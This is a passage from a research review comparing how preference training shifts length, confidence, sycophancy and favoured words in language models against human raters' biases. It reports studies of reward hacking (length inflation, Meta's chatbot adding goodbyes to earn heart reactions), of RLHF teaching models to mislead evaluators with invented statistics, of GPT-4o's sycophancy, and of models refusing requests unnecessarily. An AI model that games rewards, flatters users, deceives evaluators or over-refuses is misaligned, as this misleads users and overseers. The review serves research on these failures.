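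But Aouad and colleagues also used a fixed model in place of people, and they selected or reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy. If the raters share a bias, the reward model would only learn it more accurately from more comparisons, and the rule would then justify a larger KL budget. If a developer with 300,000 comparisons and p = 1 used the whole budget on one cue, the policy could move that cue by 5.2 standard deviations. In the worked example, where the raters never tire of the cue, quality at that point would be slightly below that of an ordinary output.

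## How far does training push length, compared with people?

Length is the easiest cue to compare across people and models, because researchers can count words or tokens in both. Trials and exam data show how much human raters reward length, and several training experiments have recorded how much longer a policy's answers became.

### What human raters give for extra words

The cleanest human evidence comes from the NeurIPS trial in which Goldberg and colleagues padded reviews to 600–850 words. The evaluators, none of whom had seen the reviews before, gave the short versions an average of 3.73 out of 7 and the long versions 4.29. When one evaluator read the short version of a review and another read the long one, the long version scored higher 64% of the time, counting ties as half.

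Evaluators also thought that the padded reviews showed a better understanding of the paper (by 0.25 points on a five-point scale), supported their claims better (0.31) and were more constructive (0.37). Experience may have reduced the bias a little, since meta-reviewers, who oversee several papers and their reviewers, gave 0.39 extra points for padding, compared with 0.58 from ordinary reviewers. The trial was too small to establish that difference. All the evaluators were volunteers whose scores had no consequences, so they may have read less carefully than they would for a real decision.

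The study's model of how ratings vary implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so padding raised the score by about 0.43 standard deviations. That is roughly 0.09 standard deviations per hundred words, compared with 0.5 for the school essays that Fleckenstein and colleagues analysed, where extra words usually added some content.

The link between length and grades also depends on how much time writers have. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman compared results from College Board reports, a 2010 study and his own tests at MIT. For essays written in 25 minutes, length accounted for 40% to 60% of the variation in human grades (a correlation of 0.63 to 0.77). With an hour to write, the share fell to about 20%, and with 72 hours to 10% or less. In a psychology course with no time limit but a 1,250-word maximum, it was 1.7%.

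Perelman argues that length matters so much in short tests because students have to write about a subject they may never have considered, with no set length to aim for. Someone who writes 500 words in 25 minutes probably has more to say, or is more fluent, than someone who writes 200. With three days, almost anyone can write 500 words, so one can infer much less about the writer from length.

A word limit narrows the range of essay lengths, so the graders need not have changed how they score. If the limit halved the spread of lengths and graders still gave the same credit per hundred words, length would account for only about a quarter as much of the variation in scores. The tests also had different students and topics. But the pattern is still a good reason not to apply the correlation from a timed exam to a language model, which is under no time pressure and can write a long answer without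 knowing more.

### How far training has lengthened answers

Singhal and colleagues trained policies on three sets of comparisons: answers to web questions labelled by human raters, answers to technical questions ranked by upvotes on a website, and dialogue data in which a language model had generated both the better and the worse replies. The policies' outputs became longer in all three cases.

To find out how much of the rise in reward came from length, the researchers sorted answers by length into 20-token bins and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. They also took eight answers to each question from the starting policy and kept the longest. The longest of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so comparing these longest answers with the average gives a rough estimate of the ordinary spread in length, and therefore of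 displacement.

| Training data | Average tokens, before and after | Estimated standard deviation before | Displacement, in standard deviations | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions | 100 and 230 | 29 | 4.5 | 2% |
| Technical questions | 203 and 257 | 32 | 1.7 | 53% |
| Dialogue | 59 and 94 | 41 | 0.9 | 27% |

The displacement for web questions is close to the four standard deviations in the earlier worked examples, but the other two are much smaller. Answers to technical questions were already near the experiment's maximum length, so they had little room to grow. The 2% figure is also less certain than it looks, because few answers from before training were similar in length to those from after it. With the tripled KL penalty, which kept the two sets of answers closer together, the share not due to length was 15%.

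Neither the padding trial nor the exam data show how far people lengthen their own work to please a rater. But to match the policy's displacement of 4.5, an average student in the study by Fleckenstein and colleagues would have had to write about 680 words in thirty minutes instead of 311. The longest essay in the study had 727 words, so training moved the policy's average answer almost as far as the longest essay was from the average one.

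Reward models in these experiments were also more sensitive to length than human raters seem to be. Among eight answers to the same question, reward correlated with length at 0.72 for web questions, 0.55 for technical questions and 0.67 for dialogue. An answer one standard deviation longer thus tended to receive a reward 0.55 to 0.72 standard deviations higher. For the padded reviews, the corresponding figure is about 0.07 if reviews vary in length as much as the essays did. The reward correlations do not control for answer quality, so they probably overstate the models' sensitivity to length.

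Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length. The reward was highest at a chosen target, such as 156 tokens for web questions, and fell steadily on either side. AI systems that imitate human annotators compared the resulting answers with those of the starting policy.

| Training data | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with the length-only reward | Average tokens with the length-only reward |
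|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions | 58% | 56% | 118 |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% | 252 |
| Dialogue | 63% | 64% | 98 |

A reward based only on length reproduced nearly all of the apparent improvement. A preference for longer answers among the judges would not fully explain this. For web questions, the longest of eight ordinary answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the length-only policy's answers were shorter and won more often. Training for length must therefore have changed the answers in other ways too. One suggested explanation is that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive filler, so the policy had to become more descriptive to produce longer answers.

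The web questions also provide some evidence that judges' approval levels off as answers get longer. An increase of 18 tokens, or 0.6 standard deviations, was enough to win 56% of comparisons, while the ordinary policy added 130 tokens and won 58%. Most of the extra length increased the reward but hardly improved the judges' approval.

Training also lengthens the answers of newer models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3, an open model, on requests from real users. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult requests with an AI judge, the larger model's answers grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens and its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. On AlpacaEval, which also uses an AI judge,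 the smaller model's answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens, but its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

Training made these answers 2.0 to 2.7 times as long, and the padded reviews were 2.8 times as long as the originals. The padding trial tested human raters on about as large a change as training produces. Li and colleagues do not report how much answers to the same prompt varied in length before training. If the variation relative to average length was the same as for the web answers, doubling the length would be a displacement of about 3.5.

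The reward model in this experiment, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, did not seem very sensitive to length. When Lamparth and colleagues tested it on answers from a small Llama model, the correlation between its scores and length was only 0.13 within each AlpacaEval prompt and 0.02 within each mathematics problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds signs of overcorrection in reward models trained to have no length bias. A weak preference can still shift length a lot if the KL penalty is small or training is long. The correlation may also have been stronger in the Qwen3 policies' answers.

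### Raters, reward models and the training method

An automatic scorer can learn to rely on length just by imitating human graders. Perelman describes this problem in e-rater, an essay-grading program. It had separate measures of organization and development, but two researchers at the company that made it found that both correlated so strongly with word count that length could replace either one.

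For the web questions, a rough calculation attributes about 70% of the reward model's reliance on length to the human raters and 30% to its own errors. The raters preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time, and the reward model predicted their choices with 61.5% accuracy. If the quantities are jointly normal, agreement in a share p of pairs corresponds to a correlation of sin(π(p − ½)), which is 0.18 for length and 0.35 for the reward model. A reward model that only reproduced the raters' preference would then correlate with length at 0.18 / 0.35, or about 0.50, which is about 70% of the measured 0.72. If training shifts length in proportion to the reward model's reliance on it, the same split applies to the drift in length. The raters' share could be smaller, since a more accurate reward model would rely less on length to fit the same choices, and part of their preference was probably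 for useful content. The measured correlation and the raters' choices also came from different sets of answers.

The reward model probably exaggerated the preference because length was easy to learn. Singhal and colleagues found that, during training, it scored the two answers almost equally in most comparisons. When it was confident but wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher. The researchers balanced the web data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. This removed the positive correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Balancing worked much better for technical questions, where it cut the policy's answers from 203 to 148 tokens, and the new answers beat the ordinary trained policy's in 57% of comparisons.

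In other experiments, some of the growth in length comes from how training calculates its updates, not from anyone's preference for long answers. *CAPE* (2025) summarizes research showing that common training methods can favour long answers because of how they average over tokens. Suppose a wrong answer receives a reward of −1, divided equally among its tokens. Each token in a 100-token answer gets −0.01, but each token in a 1,000-token answer gets only −0.001, so training discourages the longer answer less. The objective Li and colleagues give for their experiment does not divide by length, so this effect shouldn't explain their results if their code follows it.

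Length can also change when the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that one model's answers grew longer when it was trained on two sets of problems and shrank sharply when it was trained on only one of them. Whether longer attempts succeed more or less often may depend on the problem. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), length rose rapidly during RLHF, but mostly in the model's reasoning, which the reward model did not receive as input. Its developers therefore distinguish this growth from reward hacking. Rewarding brevity among good answers reduced verbosity by 30% without loss of accuracy.

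### What a length penalty did to confidence and accuracy

If a reward model over-rewards length, an obvious remedy is to charge for each token. Lamparth and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and the same Skywork reward model. They used GRPO with

adjusted reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100),

where λ was 0, 4 or 8. Each setting had four runs of 600 updates.

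They then asked the models 1,000 free-form questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, and told them to state the probability that each answer was right. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and how often the answers were correct. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
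|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Correct on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The strongest penalty shortened answers by 17% compared with no penalty. Without the penalty, confidence and free-form accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the researchers conclude that the penalty, not RLHF itself, caused the changes in both. Multiple-choice results hardly changed, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have seen a complete success.

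Most of the problem was lost accuracy, although the paper emphasizes overconfidence. The gap between average confidence and accuracy widened by 19 percentage points, from 24 to 43, with 15 points coming from more wrong answers and 4 from higher stated confidence. Confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer carried higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% without the penalty to 65% under the strongest penalty. The models' tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user objected did not change significantly.

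Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for this effect, where removing one bias from the reward shifts optimization onto another. They suspect that the penalty discouraged caveats, and other research has found that reward models tend to give answers with caveats lower scores. However, they did not test whether this reward model favoured confidence, or whether the policy came to rely on it more. They used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Results also varied a lot across the four runs with the strongest penalty, with a 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy of 29% to 52%.

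Training also cut off every answer at 256 tokens. This probably explains why answers grew by only 12 tokens without the penalty, while the Qwen3 models doubled theirs with the same reward model. Confidence and accuracy held steady in this experiment, where length barely changed, but they might not if length doubled.

The side effect may differ between models. Miao and colleagues, whose 2025 results Lamparth and colleagues discuss, applied the same kind of penalty to three other models. An AI judge still found that the answers got worse late in training, but the problem Miao and colleagues identified was excessive caution, with models refusing requests unnecessarily.

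The form of the penalty may also matter. Li and colleagues argue that subtracting a charge for length gives a policy an easy way to earn reward, since it can write something very short even if the answer is poor. They multiply the reward instead:

adjusted reward = reward / (1 + α × length / average length of the group).

With the chosen α of 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. A worthless answer earns almost no reward at any length, so shortening it gains almost nothing. With this method, the larger Qwen3 model averaged 1,178 tokens on Arena-Hard-Auto, almost exactly its original length, and scored 92.8, slightly better than the model that doubled its length. The smaller model scored 44.1 on AlpacaEval with 859 tokens, instead of 33.9 with 1,993. The longer answers evidently weren't necessary for the improvement. But these results cover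 only scores and length, so they wouldn't show whether the multiplied penalty also made the models more confident.

### Why tests on a fixed sample can miss this

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues, who call this set the audit distribution, prove that no score calculated from it can reliably show whether the correction will help once a policy optimizes against the corrected model.

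In the proof's example, each answer has three features, called length, confidence and quality. The original reward is the sum of all three, but only quality matters. The developer removes length from the reward, leaving confidence plus quality. In the audit sample, the features are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1.

Now consider four possible starting policies. The features have the same standard deviations in all four, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated, but each policy has different correlations with length. As in the earlier calculation for correlated cues, rewarding length at a rate of 1 moves any other feature by its correlation with length, divided by β. Removing that reward takes the shift away:

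change in a feature = −(its correlation with length) / β.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5/β | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5/β | +0.5/β | Better quality, with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5/β | −0.1/β | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5/β | Overcorrection |

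The reward model, the correction and the audit sample are identical in all four cases, so any score based only on them must be identical too, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in the sample. The results differ because each policy starts with a different relationship between the features, and the sample doesn't contain that relationship. Confidence falls in two of these cases, but it would rise if its correlation with length were negative, as it may have been for the Llama model.

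The proof requires the audit sample to differ from what the starting policy writes. An auditor who samples from the starting policy and knows β can estimate the outcome by weighting each answer by exp(reward/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when training moves the policy far from its starting point, because an ordinary sample then contains almost no answers like those of the trained policy.

Lamparth and colleagues also found this gap in practice. They applied an existing correction to five reward models. It estimates how scores rise with length across all answers and subtracts that trend. On AlpacaEval, it cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n sampling only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Some reward models had switched to giving shorter answers higher scores. When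 one of the corrected models was used to choose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Another correction removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal representation. It did better, bringing the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five models on AlpacaEval and improving the chosen answers for four of them.

Audit scores are still somewhat informative. In a study by Wen and colleagues that the paper cites, the accuracy of ten reward models on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well they guided best-of-n sampling, and 0.61 with how well they guided PPO. But to detect substitution, developers need to optimize a policy against the corrected reward and measure its answers, including features the correction did not target. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting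 such biases and found none that reported enough of these measurements to rule out substitution.

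## How far does training push confidence, fluency and agreement?

A person or another model has to judge how confident, fluent or agreeable an answer is, and studies of these cues rarely report how much people vary on the same scale. This makes a policy's displacement harder to express in standard deviations for these cues than for length.

### Confidence

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) tested how a model's confidence affects people's judgements of its answers. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They used hidden instructions to ask the models to sound cautious and uncertain in some answers, and authoritative and persuasive in others. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated each answer's assertiveness, rated its overall quality and marked its errors. The researchers also checked a sample of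 300 answers for each type of error to estimate the true error rates.

| Hidden instruction | Assertiveness (1 to 5) | Overall quality (1 to 5) | How far crowdworkers underestimated the rate of factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 2.83 | 2.95 | 5.3 points |
| None | 3.58 | 3.75 | 16.2 points |
| Be assertive | 3.73 | 3.84 | 22.3 points |

The crowdworkers missed more errors when an answer sounded confident. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

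Across all the answers, assertiveness correlated with the quality ratings at 0.68. Some of this correlation is probably legitimate, since a model may sound more confident when it has a better answer.

Asking for caution lowered the quality rating by 0.80 points, while asking for assertiveness raised it by only 0.09. The cautious instruction changed the tone much more than the assertive one did, and it made models refuse 24% of requests instead of 3.5%, which may explain part of the drop. But *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a similar asymmetry. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with expressions of certainty 0.82, and statements with expressions of doubt −1.86. Human annotators were also biased against doubt, but they did not favour certainty.

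A policy that optimizes for such ratings should therefore drop its expressions of doubt but has no reason to add claims of certainty. This limits how far training can push this cue, because an answer can't contain fewer than zero hedges. In the same study, models trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often than doubt, while base models (which have only learned to predict text) and models trained only to follow instructions expressed doubt more often. Dropping hedges could produce this reversal even if RLHF didn't make the models claim certainty more often.

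The evidence that training itself raises confidence is weaker. Hosking and colleagues found that, at the same quality rating, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B, which Cohere fine-tuned on preference scores in a different way. They call this evidence preliminary because the models also differ in size, data and developer. In a more controlled experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, RLHF raised stated confidence only when they also penalized length. But they asked the model for a probability instead of rating its tone, and a model can sound more assertive without stating higher probabilities.

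*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) cites earlier findings that RLHF can make models more overconfident in what they say. It leaves comparing models after each stage of training to future work, so the contribution of each stage remains unclear. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that the policy's choice of words became steadily more predictable throughout training. This is a kind of confidence, but it differs from the confidence a reader sees, since a model can be almost certain to write "I'm not sure".

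None of these studies compares the models' confidence with the range found among people, and the experiment with competing advisers measured confidence on a different scale.

### Do people accept more wrong answers after training?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a given problem.

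For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this rule because people checking programs in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests.

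The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. They judged answers the model gave before and after training without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgements. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

| Task and reward | Change in share of answers approved | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers accepted, before and after |
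|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases, and with the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance after training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got right cannot explain the increase.

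The evaluators were at least as careful with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions with both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540). They often accepted arguments that contained invented statistics. The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on their own tests, which those programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full test set and the earlier model's passed 58%, but the evaluators' tests found errors only in the earlier model's program.

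When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often. They concluded that ordinary RLHF can teach a model to mislead people even if the developer doesn't intend it.

Other researchers later inspected the code and disputed that conclusion. During training on the reading questions, the policy received only 482 tokens of each passage, about a tenth of the average length and usually too little to work out the answer. The reward models received none of the passage, only the question, the two options and the argument. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to be right more often, and the reward models could not detect invented evidence. When the critics reran the original training, the resulting models chose the same option about 98% of the time, with some favoring A and others B.

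The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both it and the policy the full passage. They also used a policy that could handle longer texts and had it explain its reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed close to 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore cannot be the only reason for the original result. The older policy or the form of its answers probably mattered too.

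The original team replied that many developers shorten texts during training because computing power is limited. It also argued that people with little time can't check a long article, so a reward model without the passage is a realistic substitute for them. This second argument seems only partly convincing, because the evaluators in the team's own study had the passage for three minutes. The team still considers the deception unintended, but accepts that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

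The critique does not undermine the finding that people accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models. A policy that learns to convince a reward model can therefore also convince people. But the experiment provides little evidence about how often this happens when the policy and the reward model have the information they need. The critics did not repeat the human part of the study, so wrong answers may have become more convincing in their version too, even though there were fewer of them.

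The programming result is less affected because only about 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the policy's input limit, but nobody has rerun this part without the limit. A reward based on two simple tests is also crude, and a developer could easily add harder ones.

### What live users reward

The evaluators in that study earned money for being right, whereas chatbot users usually rate an answer because they liked or disliked it. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

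The update had several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

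OpenAI's standard tests of the update had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it had seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive user data. That data was a weak safeguard, because users who enjoy agreement may approve of a sycophantic model both during training and in the trial meant to catch the problem.

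OpenAI's account includes no figures for how much more the model agreed with people, and no comparison with how much people agree with one another. The company judged that the answers had become worse. The case shows that users' ratings can contribute to a noticeable change in a widely used model, but not how large the change was or how much of it came from the ratings.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports Meta's results from a similar kind of training. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart emoji, called a "love reaction", to a reply, and about one message in a thousand receives one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight this reward had. All three also received rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights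 of 0.7 and 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on love reactions | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but their length changed by no more than 2%, because the researchers had made sure the love reward correlated little with length. The model also began to end conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In one conversation, it answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice to chat. Users often give a heart when they say goodbye, and messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one. The researchers describe the repeated goodbyes in the most strongly optimized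 version as reward hacking.

These goodbyes probably explain little of the gain. If a message with "bye" is twice as likely to get a love reaction, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase love reactions by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, such as the warmer tone. A developer who removed every unnecessary goodbye might leave most of the displacement in place.

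Tripling the weight roughly tripled the gain in love reactions but quadrupled the loss in helpfulness, as one would expect if a cue harms quality more and more as it moves further from its ordinary level. However, the love reactions came from real users, while the helpfulness figures come from a reward model that imitates trained annotators. Han and colleagues did not compare the chatbot's warmth with that of people.

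### How much agreement comes from preference training?

Many researchers attribute sycophancy to training on human preferences, but few have checked whether models were already sycophantic before that stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this in three open models with three to eight billion parameters, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The models' developers published versions from several stages of training, including text prediction, imitation and preference training. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also had a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

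The researchers used three tests. The first measured how often a model gave up a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objected. In the second, the model received a user's description of themselves and their opinions, then was asked to choose between two positions. The third measured excessive validation, indirect advice and acceptance of the user's assumptions in answers to personal questions. The table shows results averaged across the three models.

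| Test | After learning to predict text | After imitation | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protects the user's feelings and self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the increase in agreement happened before preference training, which raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Not every form of agreement increased. On the first test, the models became less likely to abandon a correct answer during training.

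But percentage points can understate changes near the top of a scale. Tülu 3 agreed with the user's opinion 72.1% of the time at first, 84.8% after imitation and 92.0% after preference training. Imitation multiplied the odds of agreement by 2.2 and preference training by 2.1, so the two stages had almost the same effect on that measure. The KL-regularized optimum also multiplies odds, so odds are the more natural scale for comparing training stages.

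Preference training may also have influenced the earlier stage indirectly. Yang and colleagues note that many of the example answers came from leading AI models that had already gone through preference training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that sycophancy can spread between models even through answers that look harmless. A model became more sycophantic when it was trained on pairs in which a more sycophantic model wrote all the preferred answers and a less sycophantic one wrote all the rejected answers.

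AI models judged all the results in the study by Yang and colleagues. Only the test about feelings and self-image has a human comparison, in which the same AI judge scored answers people wrote. The comparison gives a human average but not the range between individuals. A higher score on the first test means lower quality, because the test counts correct answers that the model abandoned. The other two tests measure agreement without checking whether the user was right.

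Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated two things that such tests usually mix together: how much a user's claim influences the model, and how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions and read the probability of each option directly, so they did not need a judge. They measured

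lead = log P(model's own answer) − log P(suggested answer),

and defined the push of a claim as the amount by which it reduced the lead. A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as its lead.

Suppose a claim has a push of 2. A model that gives its own answer 20 times the probability of the suggested one has a lead of 3.0 and will keep its answer. A model that gives its own answer only four times the probability has a lead of 1.4 and may switch. The claim influenced both models equally, but the second would score as more sycophantic on a test that counts changed answers. Training usually makes models more confident in their answers, so it can reduce the number of changed answers without making a model less responsive to the user.

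Even without further training, every base model shifted its answer towards a claim in the question, and a claim by a professor had more influence than one by an unreliable source. When the user objected without giving a reason or an alternative, base models largely kept their answers, but every version with further training gave in more often. When the objection named an alternative, most of the models with further training abandoned firm answers about as often as uncertain ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance with the user, because a model weighing evidence should defend its firm answers more often.

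This seems to contradict the finding by Yang and colleagues that base models gave up correct answers most often. But their simulated users supported objections with justifications and citations, and an AI judge had to interpret free-form replies, some of them malformed. A base model may well give way to a detailed argument but ignore a bare objection. Both studies found some agreement with users before preference training, so not all of a chatbot's sycophancy can be attributed to human raters.

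*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimization increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the starting policy's high-scoring answers. This is the same condition as the positive covariance in the Price equation. It probably holds for some models and subjects but not others, which may be why preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine cases.

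### Favoured words and punctuation

Fluency is hard to measure as a single quality, but researchers can count the words and punctuation that make a text sound polished. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020. One was the base model, and the other had been trained further, including on preferences. The further-trained version used the verb "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with 4.3 for the base model, and "nuanced" 51 times, compared with 0.6. The increase for "nuanced" is less certain because the base model used the word only once or twice in total.

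The researchers also compared the trained model's text with the real second halves of the abstracts. The trained model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors did. This is better evidence of a departure from human writing than there is for confidence, though it compares the model with the authors' average and doesn't account for differences between authors.

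To test whether people prefer these words, Juzek and Ward chose 30 pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, in which one abstract used more of the favoured words. Most of the 400 people they recruited were from African countries, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. In the 4,039 ratings left after excluding careless participants, people preferred the abstract with more favoured words 52.4% of the time.

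Under the reward model's formula, that corresponds to an advantage of 0.096 in reward, about the same as in the earlier example of long and short answers. The two abstracts differed in more than one word, so suppose a single rare word accounted for half of this. With β = 0.02, the optimal policy would use that word 11 times as often as the starting policy, but with β = 0.1, only 1.6 times as often. A preference too small for most writers to notice can produce a large shift, but only when the KL penalty is weak.

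The preference also seems to reverse when a text uses too many favoured words. In the pairs with the largest difference in favoured words, the abstract with more of them contained "nuanced", and people chose it 46.6% of the time. In the other pairs, they chose the abstract with more favoured words 54.5% of the time. Juzek and Ward did not plan this comparison and say it needs more data, but it is consistent with a preference that first rises and then falls as a text uses more of these words.

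Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause of the overuse because they knew of no evidence that imitation contributes to it. The later results on sycophancy make it less safe to rule out imitation, which could have taught the model its favoured words too. The study didn't measure whether the trained model's abstracts were better or worse.

Training can also reduce a stylistic cue. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted em dashes, which many readers associate with AI. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per thousand words and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, while Meta's final Llama models used none. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 per thousand words, so Meta's later training removed them. The paper attributes the differences to each company's RLHF, but its comparison of base and final models can't separate RLHF from other training after the base stage. The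 results do show that whether training increases or reduces a cue depends on the developer.

Training can evidently narrow the spread of a cue as well as shift its average, and the average alone can hide that loss of variety. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared models' writing with human texts along several dimensions of style, and found that a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest overall. It also compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with its instruction-tuned version, and found that some of the tuned version's texts clustered at nearly the same point on two of the dimensions.

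## What happens when people and optimizers work on the same human bias?

People and policies have mostly been studied on different tasks with different raters, so a gap between them could have several causes. A few experiments come closer to a direct test because people and optimizers try to influence the same kind of person under the same rules.

### A game with 25 rewards on each side

The best-controlled of these tests is a game in which a participant chooses between two options 100 times and wins a cent whenever the chosen option carries a reward. A designer decides which options carry rewards on each trial, and must place exactly 25 rewards on each option over the game. The designer wants the participant to choose one of the options, the target, as often as possible. Participants see only the result of their own choice, so they never learn whether the other option carried a reward.

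The participant is in effect the rater, and the designer is the performer or the policy. Both options carry the same number of rewards, so if participants strongly prefer the target on average, the designer has exploited something about how people learn.

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, announced a competition to design the best schedule of rewards. Entrants could fix the schedule in advance or write a program that adapts it to the participant's choices. About 6 × 10^46 fixed schedules satisfy the rules, far too many to try on people, so a search needs a model that predicts how people will choose.

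To show how much the choice of model matters, Dan and Loewenstein simulated a player who follows Q-learning, a standard model in which people estimate each option's value from past rewards and more often choose the option with the higher estimate. Some designs came from a search based on Q-learning, and others from a search based on a rival model called CATIE. A naive design put the target's rewards first and the other option's rewards last.

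| Design | Target choices, fixed schedule | Target choices, adaptive schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 55% | – |
| Search with the right model (Q-learning) | 64% | 70% |
| Search with the wrong model (CATIE) | 53% | 52% |

Search easily beat the naive design when it used the right model, but did slightly worse with the wrong one, where the freedom to adapt didn't help.

### An optimizer that practised on a model of people

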